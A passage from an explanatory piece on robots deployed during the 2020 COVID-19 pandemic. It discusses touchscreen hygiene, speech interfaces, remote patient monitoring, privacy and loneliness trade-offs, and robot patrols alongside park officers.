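Some robots, such as the one at Ben-Gurion University, have touchscreens that many visitors use. The virus could in principle pass from one user to the next this way, but none of the robot experiments traced an infection to a screen. The CDC later played down the risk from surfaces, so queuing for the robot may have been more dangerous than touching its screen.

A robot can avoid the problem by starting when someone approaches or by accepting speech. But a robot that accepts only speech shuts out some deaf people, and it works badly in noisy places, as Nao did in the Paris waiting room. A simple compromise is to keep the screen and put hand sanitizer next to it.

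### When a robot replaces a person

Many of the robots deployed in 2020 were meant to reduce human contact. Of the 240 deployments that Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer found, 200 had at least one function in which a robot acted as a go-between for people who would otherwise have met. In 59, robots monitored patients, for example by measuring blood pressure or oxygen levels. Some sent video of patients to nurses or stored readings in the patients' medical records, which could reduce patients' privacy as well as their contact with people.

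A nurse who takes a patient's blood pressure may also notice that the patient is frightened or has not eaten. A robot could miss this, but it spares the nurse a risk of infection. Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer cite evidence that isolation and lockdowns harmed mental health, but this does not show that robots made patients lonelier. For someone in isolation in 2020, the alternative to a video call through a robot was often no visit. Robots are more likely to make patients lonelier if a hospital or care home keeps them after the emergency and uses them to justify fewer visits.

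Contact with the public can be dangerous for staff in other ways. In early May 2020, a man who was illegally cutting plants and not wearing a mask stabbed a Singapore parks officer during an altercation, the Los Angeles Times reported. A robot could handle some of these encounters, but during the Spot trial an officer still had to walk beside it.
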